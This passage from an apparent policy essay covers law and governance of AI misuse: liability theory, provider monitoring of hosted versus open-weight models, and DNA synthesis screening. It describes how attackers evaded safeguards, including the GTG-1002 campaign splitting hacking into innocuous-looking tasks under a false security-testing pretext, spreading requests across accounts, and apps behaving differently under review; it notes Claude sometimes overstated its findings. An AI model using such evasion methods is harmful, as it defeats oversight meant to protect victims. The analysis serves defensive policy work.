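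The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the same worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his main thought experiment, in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

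Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development would at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation left its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. *Civilizational Vulnerabilities* summarises the default condition as one in which states can't reliably watch and intercept individuals or small groups, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing. Bostrom also assumed that a few people, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, so for them G exceeds any possible S.

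A general-purpose model would be a black ball of this kind only if it made mass killing easy from start to finish, including the laboratory work. Some critics therefore want researchers to map which dangerous technologies are possible before governments act on the hypothesis. They also warn that expanded surveillance could lead to totalitarian rule, and that heavier policing could radicalise people and so add to the residual.

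These replies are a problem for people who support use-based regulation to protect freedom. If many people could each cause a catastrophe and nobody may restrict the technology itself, the state has to rely more on watching its users. A government that could watch every user would have much of the concentrated power that Howard feared.

### Arresting people before the attack

The police can act before anyone dies. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguished three times at which the state can intervene: before a dangerous act, after the act whether or not it did harm, and after the harm. He favoured intervening earlier when offenders are hard to catch or too poor to pay. He gives the example of a reservoir, where a fence may be the best protection if a polluter would be hard to catch.

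He also showed why punishing an act can deter people when punishing only the resulting harm would not. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law makes them pay only when harm occurs, they need assets of at least 500 for the expected loss to match the benefit, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law instead always fines them 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough.

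Criminal law can punish people before they cause harm, through offenses such as attempt, conspiracy and the possession of dangerous things. Section 175 punishes an attempt or conspiracy to make a biological weapon as severely as the finished crime. It also allows up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, so prosecutors need not prove that the owner meant it as a weapon. An early arrest can also stop people whom the threat of prison may not deter, such as suicidal attackers, by detaining them before they can release a pathogen.

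This is the best reply supporters of conduct-based law have, but AI could weaken parts of it. A conspiracy needs an agreement between at least two people, any of whom may talk to the police. Someone who gets technical help from a model instead of recruiting a microbiologist has one fewer accomplice who might do so. Asking software for help is also unlikely to count as an agreement.

American courts generally require a "substantial step" towards a crime to convict someone of attempting it, and reading or asking questions is usually not enough. Possessing a pathogen is much clearer evidence, but by then the owner may have little left to do except release it.

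Preparation for computer crime is somewhat easier to prosecute. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to obtain a program or data with the intention of using it for hacking, and a downloaded model could probably qualify. But millions of people download models for ordinary reasons, so the prosecutor would need evidence of intent beyond the download itself. For all these offences, police can make an arrest before the harm only if somebody notices the preparation, which depends largely on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

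### Paying for harm or preventing it

Civil liability threatens people with damages instead of prison. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through liability after harm or safety rules before it: differences in knowledge between the authorities and private parties, the chance that the responsible party can't pay, the chance that nobody sues them, and administrative costs.

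Liability has an advantage when private parties understand a risk better than the state does, because a court can treat the harm as evidence that the conduct was dangerous. Malicious users know their own plans better than a regulator does, but the state does not need to see a pandemic to know that releasing a pathogen is dangerous. The danger is less certain for earlier decisions, such as a developer's decision to release a model with weak safeguards. The developer will usually know more about the model than the government does, but the government may know more about weapons.

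Safety rules have an advantage over liability when those responsible for harm can't pay for all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, since they lose everything either way. The same is true of companies. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, and its model carries a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000 of enabling an attack that does $100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year but reduce the company's expected liability by only $100,000, so liability alone wouldn't give the company enough reason to buy it.

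- The safeguard would reduce expected damage to society by $100 million a year.
- It would reduce the company's expected payments by only $100,000 a year, because the company can never lose more than $100 million.

The company therefore saves $900,000 a year by leaving the safeguard out, even if a court were certain to hold it liable. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had at least $1 billion to lose.

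Insurance could cover damages that judgment-proof parties can't pay, but they have little reason to buy it. If the person in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have borne. Making insurance compulsory solves this problem, but it may make people less careful if the insurer can't see their precautions.

Some defendants never reach court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from the problem of defendants who appear but can't pay. A malicious user of AI could easily present both problems.

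Administrative costs favour liability for users and safety rules for developers. Most dangerous behaviour harms nobody, so courts hear far fewer cases if they act only after harm occurs. Shavell guessed that judging all the behaviour that could lead to an ordinary accident claim would produce at least a thousand times as many cases. Checking every user of a popular model would be expensive for the same reason, whereas inspecting the few companies that train the most capable models would be fairly cheap for a government.

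Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. But his theory concerns accidents, so it applies more to a careless developer than to a terrorist planning mass murder, who is unlikely to be deterred by having to pay damages.

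### The dispute over suing developers

Since the attacker probably can't pay, lawyers interested in AI have concentrated on the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that American developers already risk liability under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. In one of the paper's examples, a company releases a model without carefully testing how people might misuse it, and someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company could plausibly be liable if reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attacker.

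Whether a developer is held liable for a user's misuse would depend heavily on the court. Courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but developers have publicly warned about misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue this. Some courts, however, have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse of their products was foreseeable. A victim must also show that the developer's conduct contributed to the harm, and someone whose bank details were stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

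Van der Merwe and his co-authors thought that tort law could help while there was little regulation, and could supplement regulation later, but could not replace it. Damages can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harm larger than everything it owns. Liability also has less effect on companies that underestimate their models' dangers, and these may be the companies most eager to release them. Fear of a lawsuit may discourage a company from investigating risks, because its records could later help a plaintiff.

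Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that changes to the law could overcome the problem of very large harms. He argued that if courts can't make developers pay after a catastrophe, they should make them pay for the risk of one when something smaller goes wrong. He imagined an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If the court also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

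This proposal deals with the judgment-proof problem directly, since the company pays while it still exists. Weil accepted that it would need a substantial change in the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages, but the ratio in his example is 200 to 1. Someone also has to estimate the 0.2 per cent figure. Weil argued that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury can make a better one because it has seen how the system failed.

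A harder problem is that dangerous deployments don't always cause a smaller accident first, and Weil acknowledged that his approach works poorly when such accidents are unlikely. If only one in ten deployments with this risk led to a lawsuit over a smaller accident, the expected punitive payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the $2 billion expected harm. Raising the award to $20 billion would make the two equal, but many companies could not pay it. With malicious use, even a near miss may give nobody grounds to sue. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack is not known to have made anyone ill, so it would have produced no injured plaintiff.

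The two sides also disagreed about strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil preferred it because a company that only has to take reasonable care has no reason to look for better safety methods. Van der Merwe and his co-authors saw that advantage but worried more that strict liability would discourage useful innovation.

Shavell's 1986 paper complicates Weil's argument because it shows that when a defendant can't pay in full, a negligence rule can create a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability. Under negligence, taking proper care removes the liability entirely. For the example company with $100 million, the safeguard would save $200,000 a year under negligence, if it satisfied the court, and $100,000 under strict liability. Both savings are far below the safeguard's $1 million cost.

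To increase the money available, Friedman (2025) proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if one leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it all, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its estimated riskiness, based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman hoped that the companies would then monitor one another and share safety tools, since each could lose money through a competitor's mistake. The shared liability could begin only after the responsible company had run out of money, to stop companies from taking more risks at their competitors' expense.

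Monitoring is the most useful part of this proposal, because it could happen before any harm. The shared fund would still be limited. Friedman cited an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and AI companies would probably struggle to raise that much after a catastrophe one of them had caused. He also noted that the scheme depends on courts being willing to hold the first company liable, because the other companies have little to fear if courts rarely do so.

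### When liability for misuse becomes a duty on developers

Suing attackers for what they did fits easily within use-based regulation. A lawsuit against the developer also begins with a harmful use, but the court would then examine the developer's earlier decisions, such as how it tested the model, which safeguards it installed and whether it published the weights. Once developers expect such lawsuits, the standard of reasonable care in effect regulates development, and judges and juries decide case by case what it requires.

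Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance goes further, because the duty to insure would apply before anyone had misused the model. The required cover would rise with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and a developer could not deploy the model without either buying the insurance or showing that it had enough money of its own. Weil called the arrangement "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

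Howard, who opposed holding toolmakers liable for misuse, would presumably reject both steps. If legislators followed his advice and exempted developers, the victims of a catastrophic attack could claim damages only from people such as the attacker, who would probably be poor, missing or dead.

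## Detecting forbidden uses of hosted and open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model may be the first to notice an attacker's preparations, because every request passes through its servers. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be nobody else who can see the requests.

### From a logged request to a call to the police

Monitoring a hosted model usually involves five steps:

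1. The provider logs requests and answers, along with the sender's account, payment and connection details.
2. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of content, flag suspicious exchanges. Some can block an answer on the spot.
3. Employees read the flagged exchanges in context.
4. If the user has broken the rules, the provider suspends the account and looks for others belonging to the same person.
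5. If the danger seems serious enough, the provider tells the authorities.

People have to review the flags because, as OpenAI explains, automated systems can detect signs of danger without fully identifying what the user intends.

In June 2025 OpenAI took the first four steps with a Canadian user of ChatGPT. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that its automated system had detected the account and that it had closed it after human review. It did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that in February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

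The ban had not kept her off the service either, as she had opened a second account, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says it would've flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to police*. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its revised rules would have sent her messages to the police. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting. But OpenAI had chosen its own threshold for alerting them, and a law on use could set one for every provider.

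With a low threshold, most of the people flagged will be harmless, because people who plan mass murder are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 other people, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. At half an hour per account, checking them all would occupy about 28 reviewers for a year. A large company could afford that, but the police could hardly investigate 100,000 people, so the reviewers would have to rule out nearly all of them using only their conversations.

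### Who can see what

The table shows what each party can normally see.

| Observer | Hosted model | Open weights on a rented server | Open weights on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers, account and payment details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud company | Usually nothing about individual users | The customer's name and payment, and how much computing they use | Nothing |
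| Police | What the provider reports or a court orders it to hand over | What the cloud company reports or a court orders it to hand over | What they find by searching the computer or watching its owner |

Even with a hosted model, the developer may see very little. If a bank builds a chatbot on the developer's model, the developer can identify the bank but not the bank's customers. Some business customers also have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later review the account's full history.

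These agreements exist because people put confidential information into chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows, partly by accident, how much a provider can learn. Anthropic accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to its model Claude. While investigating, Anthropic found working passwords for several large Chinese companies and camera records that someone was using to track one person around Chengdu. The customers did not know that an American company could read this information.

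Monitoring also exposes people who may have done nothing wrong. In its cases of possible biological misuse, Anthropic withheld the scientists' names because it did not claim they meant harm, but it had shared findings from at least one case with government authorities.

### Whether a model can recognise a harmful request

Classifiers and models trained to refuse harmful requests both have to judge a request largely by its content. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that the content is often not enough. Their main example is phishing e-mails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an e-mail might say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should look at the attached file, much like the e-mails colleagues send each other every day. The model never receives the harmful attachment, so a developer could stop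 it from writing phishing e-mails only by stopping it from writing e-mails at all.

They thought biology was similar. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They therefore wanted most defences to be placed where attackers use a model's output, such as the filters that e-mail services apply to incoming messages.

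They allowed a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use the model. He objected to blanket statements that exclude either kind. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor thought refusal training could make a contribution to safety, though only a small one.

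Two of Anthropic's biology cases help show where each side is right. In 2026 a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help. A stronger model without those classifiers would have given the researcher more help with the same project. The danger in this case depended on the model, as O'Keefe's position would suggest.

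In the other case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, mostly with stated medical aims, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic, which had access to the conversations, concluded that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that a classifier therefore "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument.

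Their treatment of biology has aged less well in another respect. In 2024 they could say that the information a bioterrorist wanted from a model was readily available on the internet, and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it says it can no longer give that assurance.

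### Reading the whole account

Narayanan and Kapoor saw one notable safety advantage in closed models: the provider can review an account's past requests. An analyst who reads hundreds of requests has far more evidence than a classifier that reads one. The analyst may also be able to use a past attack as evidence of what the user intended, though in the case of a catastrophe that evidence would come too late to prevent it.

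Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and planners send a certain kind of request twice as often as other people do. One such request raises the probability that a user is a planner only to about two in a million. But if each request were independent evidence, twenty of them would multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the user would be about as likely as not to be a planner.

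Real requests aren't independent. A vaccine researcher who asks one question about viruses will probably ask many more, so innocent specialists also build up suspicious records. A planner can also split twenty requests evenly among four accounts, so that the odds for each account rise only by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, unless somebody connects the accounts.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that concealed its purpose in this way. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

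The human operators chose the targets and built a system that gave several copies of Claude separate jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates in its shorter account that people had to make only four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

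Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The deception got individual requests past the safeguards, but the activity went on long enough to trigger detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a pattern of use reveals more than a single request. But monitors have to look for the right pattern. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who also work at Anthropic, found that GTG-1002 used about as many hacking techniques as dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk. It stood out because it had automated the whole sequence.

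Anthropic detected the operation after the group had broken into some of its targets. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which Claude had extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Closing the accounts would not have removed any back doors in victims' networks, and there was evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams.

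For espionage this was a partial success, since most targets seem to have escaped and the victims could start repairs. If the group had wanted to shut down hospitals or a power grid, it could have done so before Anthropic finished investigating. Nearly all these details come from Anthropic, which also promotes Claude as a tool for defending networks.

### What providers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many smaller cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI found that offenders mostly added AI to their existing methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), however, describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written by AI, a case in which the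 model supplied skill as well as speed.

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not be typical, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

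A ban often delays misuse only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company closed the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations. The platform's operator was back within days and later began sending biology requests to more permissive models.

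Providers also see only their own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign. OpenAI learned about the campaign largely through these editing requests. The wider operation also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

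Finding one part of a covert operation is sometimes enough to uncover the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work.

These reports necessarily omit the cases that monitoring missed, so Anthropic's 832 accounts could be nearly all of its malicious cyber users or one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, and later reports have added many cases but no detection rate. An independent tester could estimate one by running, say, 200 mock operations and counting how many the provider found. Legislators who rely on monitoring would have good reason to require such tests.

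### Once the weights are public

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log to read and no account to suspend. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, distinguishes limits set in the training data, in the weights, and in the system around a deployed model. Safeguards in the surrounding system are not included when a user downloads the weights, and the user can often undo a trained refusal with more training. Anthropic acknowledges that refusals and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, and considers controlling what the model knows a more robust protection. Limits on the model's knowledge are the most likely to survive publication of the weights, although a determined user might still teach the model what its developer left out.

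Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that anyone who hosts a model, whether closed or open, be required to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The requirement would cover companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. It would also reach many users of the largest models, which need several expensive processors and are usually easier to rent than to run at home. It would miss people who run models on their own hardware, which for a smaller model can be a good laptop.

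A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it does little to detect them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but it could do little more. A licence works better on a company with a reputation and assets to protect, which might stop after a lawyer's letter. Many developers don't try to restrict use. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything.

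Malicious users still use monitored services even when they have alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that got around the company's regional block to use ChatGPT. OpenAI could not explain why they chose ChatGPT when the Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run themselves. As long as the best hosted models are more capable than open-weight ones, some offenders will accept the risk of detection, and providers will keep catching some of them through monitoring.

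Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Other estimates available that year ranged from six months to a year. These estimates are for general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

Competitors can also shorten the delay through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. The original model's safeguards do not carry over, and in Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contained little about dangerous subjects.

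If in January a closed model became able to find serious flaws in power-station software, and open-weight models were six months behind, defenders would have until July before anyone could search for the flaws unmonitored. They could use the closed model to find them first. A software company can often write a repair within weeks, but operators of old industrial equipment may take years to install it. Preparing for a new biological threat, for example by developing a vaccine, could easily take longer than six months. Monitoring the closed model helps only until an open-weight model has the same ability.

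### Cloud companies, app stores, payments and insurers

If nobody can monitor how a model is used, governments can regulate other businesses that its users depend on. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article that sorted uses into five tiers, deVadoss proposed enforcing rules at cloud and AI platforms, app stores, payment systems and insurers. Like suppliers at other chokepoints, these companies are easy for the state to find, and they already check many of their customers.

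App stores can remove harmful products that need the public as customers, but this doesn't stop someone making a pathogen, who has nothing to sell there. Their checks can also fail on consumer products. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised its service as fully human, though more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in 2026. The studio had designed the apps to behave differently while Apple and Google were reviewing them, and could hide its outside payment system during the review. After discovering the scheme, Anthropic gave both stores details they could act on.

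Payment companies can cut off an offender once someone has identified them, but they are less useful for finding offenders, because a subscription used to plan an attack looks like any other. Many of the accounts in Anthropic's cases also relied on stolen cards or false identities. Insurers can require precautions only from those who want cover, such as hospitals and banks, so they have no leverage over terrorists.

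Cloud companies matter most for open-weight models because they rent out the necessary hardware. A group in Russia that used Claude to develop software for a swarm of armed drones also rented graphics processors to train its own model. The rental company could have checked who was paying. But to learn what the processors were being used for, it would have had to inspect the customer's private data, which cloud companies promise businesses they won't do. A law could require identity checks for very large rentals with a modest loss of privacy. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt many attackers.

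### When a use rule becomes a duty on the model's provider

deVadoss's approach to AI platforms includes identity checks and limits on what a model will do for different users. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. Guru and colleagues describe a verification programme through which security professionals can get help with work that attackers also do. Anthropic thinks programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer such help with the most advanced biology.

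A legislator could write a use-based rule that forbids providers to help unverified people engineer dangerous viruses. The rule would apply only when someone asked for that help, and the provider could still train any model it liked. But to comply, the provider would have to find out before release whether the model could give such help. It would also need classifiers to recognise the requests, staff to check users and their institutions, and records that let an inspector confirm the checks. It would have to protect the weights from theft too, because anyone with a stolen copy could use it without an identity check. Supporters of model-based regulation ask for many of the same measures.

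Rules on use overlap most with rules on release when a model's weights are open. A developer can ask for identification before the first download, but it can't control who receives later copies. If a rule requiring user verification exempted open-weight models, an unverified user could switch to one. If it didn't, no developer could lawfully publish the weights of a model that could help engineer dangerous viruses, so the rule on use would also determine which models developers may release.

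## Blocking biological and cyber attacks outside the model

Supporters of use-based regulation argue that it can address the risk from open-weight models without restricting their publication, by guarding the steps an attacker must take after getting a model's advice. Nobody can start an epidemic or shut down a power grid with text alone; an attacker also has to obtain biological material or break into a computer. A supplier can refuse the order, or an engineer can repair the computer, whichever model gave the advice.

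### The argument for barriers in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They had already argued that a model often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one. They added that a model could judge intentions better with access to the user's personal information, but this would break the basic computer security rule of giving each program only the access it needs. It would also create another place from which private data could leak.

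Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences such as e-mail filters, which evolved over decades against human criminals and work the same way when a machine has written the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defence is to check what people buy. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that if developers make their models useless for finding flaws in critical software, defenders lose a tool that determined attackers can build for themselves.

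Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) generalized the approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Their measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, a hospital could avoid some ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, by keeping its scanners off the internet. It could defend itself by fixing flaws in its software, and remedy the damage by restoring files from backups. Remedies can do less in a pandemic, because a vaccine developed after the outbreak can't help people who have already died.

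Bernardi and colleagues proposed adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which they expected to become less practical as more companies learned to build advanced models. Kapoor and Narayanan went further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which contrasted resilience with nonproliferation, meaning attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argued that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions on release can therefore delay that spread by a few months at most, and keeping them effective would require ever wider powers over what people may publish.

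Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would be somewhat extraordinary too by the first two criteria, since it restricts sales before an attack and burdens suppliers who have hurt nobody. But it would be less extraordinary than a ban on publishing a model, because delaying an order is a much smaller restriction.

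*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes a main premise of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Even if adoption is slow, that would not help defenders much. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. But a hospital that wants to defend itself with AI needs a budget, trained staff and its managers' approval.

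### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic generally has to obtain a pathogen, produce it in a usable form and release it. Each stage requires things that information alone doesn't supply, such as materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (skill acquired through practice).

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can refuse an order before the design becomes a physical object. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers this currently the most promising place to intervene. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the problem full-time.

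In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes from the inside how a company that makes synthetic DNA screens orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer, their institution and their plans for the DNA before deciding whether to make it. The company may supply a vaccine laboratory but should refuse a stranger who can't explain the order.

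This check works wherever the design came from, which matters because many sources have no safeguards. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3 per cent of biological design tools (AI models specialised for biology) had safety measures in 2025. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience classed 13 such tools as high-risk, eight of which were open source.

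Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. Gammack calls the current arrangement largely an honour system and wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

### Who has to screen in late 2026

The United States ties its DNA synthesis screening rules to research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the earlier version, which required recipients of federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027.

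NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that recipients of federal funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, the DNA printers that Howard had thought worth securing. These must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

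These penalties are serious for a university, but a privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does none of this. The policy therefore affects grant holders most, and an anonymous attacker is unlikely to be one. It may still stop an insider in publicly funded research, like the FBI's final suspect in the anthrax case.

Congress could close the gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January that would direct the Department of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier that sells in the American market, whoever the buyer is. The executive policy, by contrast, can change with the next administration, and NIST's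 duties under it depend on available funding.

The proposal has unusually wide support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June, along with leaders of American companies that make the DNA. The AI companies have some self-interest in supporting it, since screening by DNA suppliers places little burden on them and weakens the argument for restricting their models.

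American law can't directly bind a supplier that sells only in other countries. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, but that incentive is weak for a small company that has none. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. In poorer countries, this is often because governments haven't considered the issue, rather than because anyone opposes screening.

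Coverage looks much better by volume, because members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which screen voluntarily, handle an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. Both figures can be right, because a few large companies do most of the business and some suppliers may screen without saying so. For preventing an attack, though, the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their market share, since an attacker needs only one.

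### How well screening works

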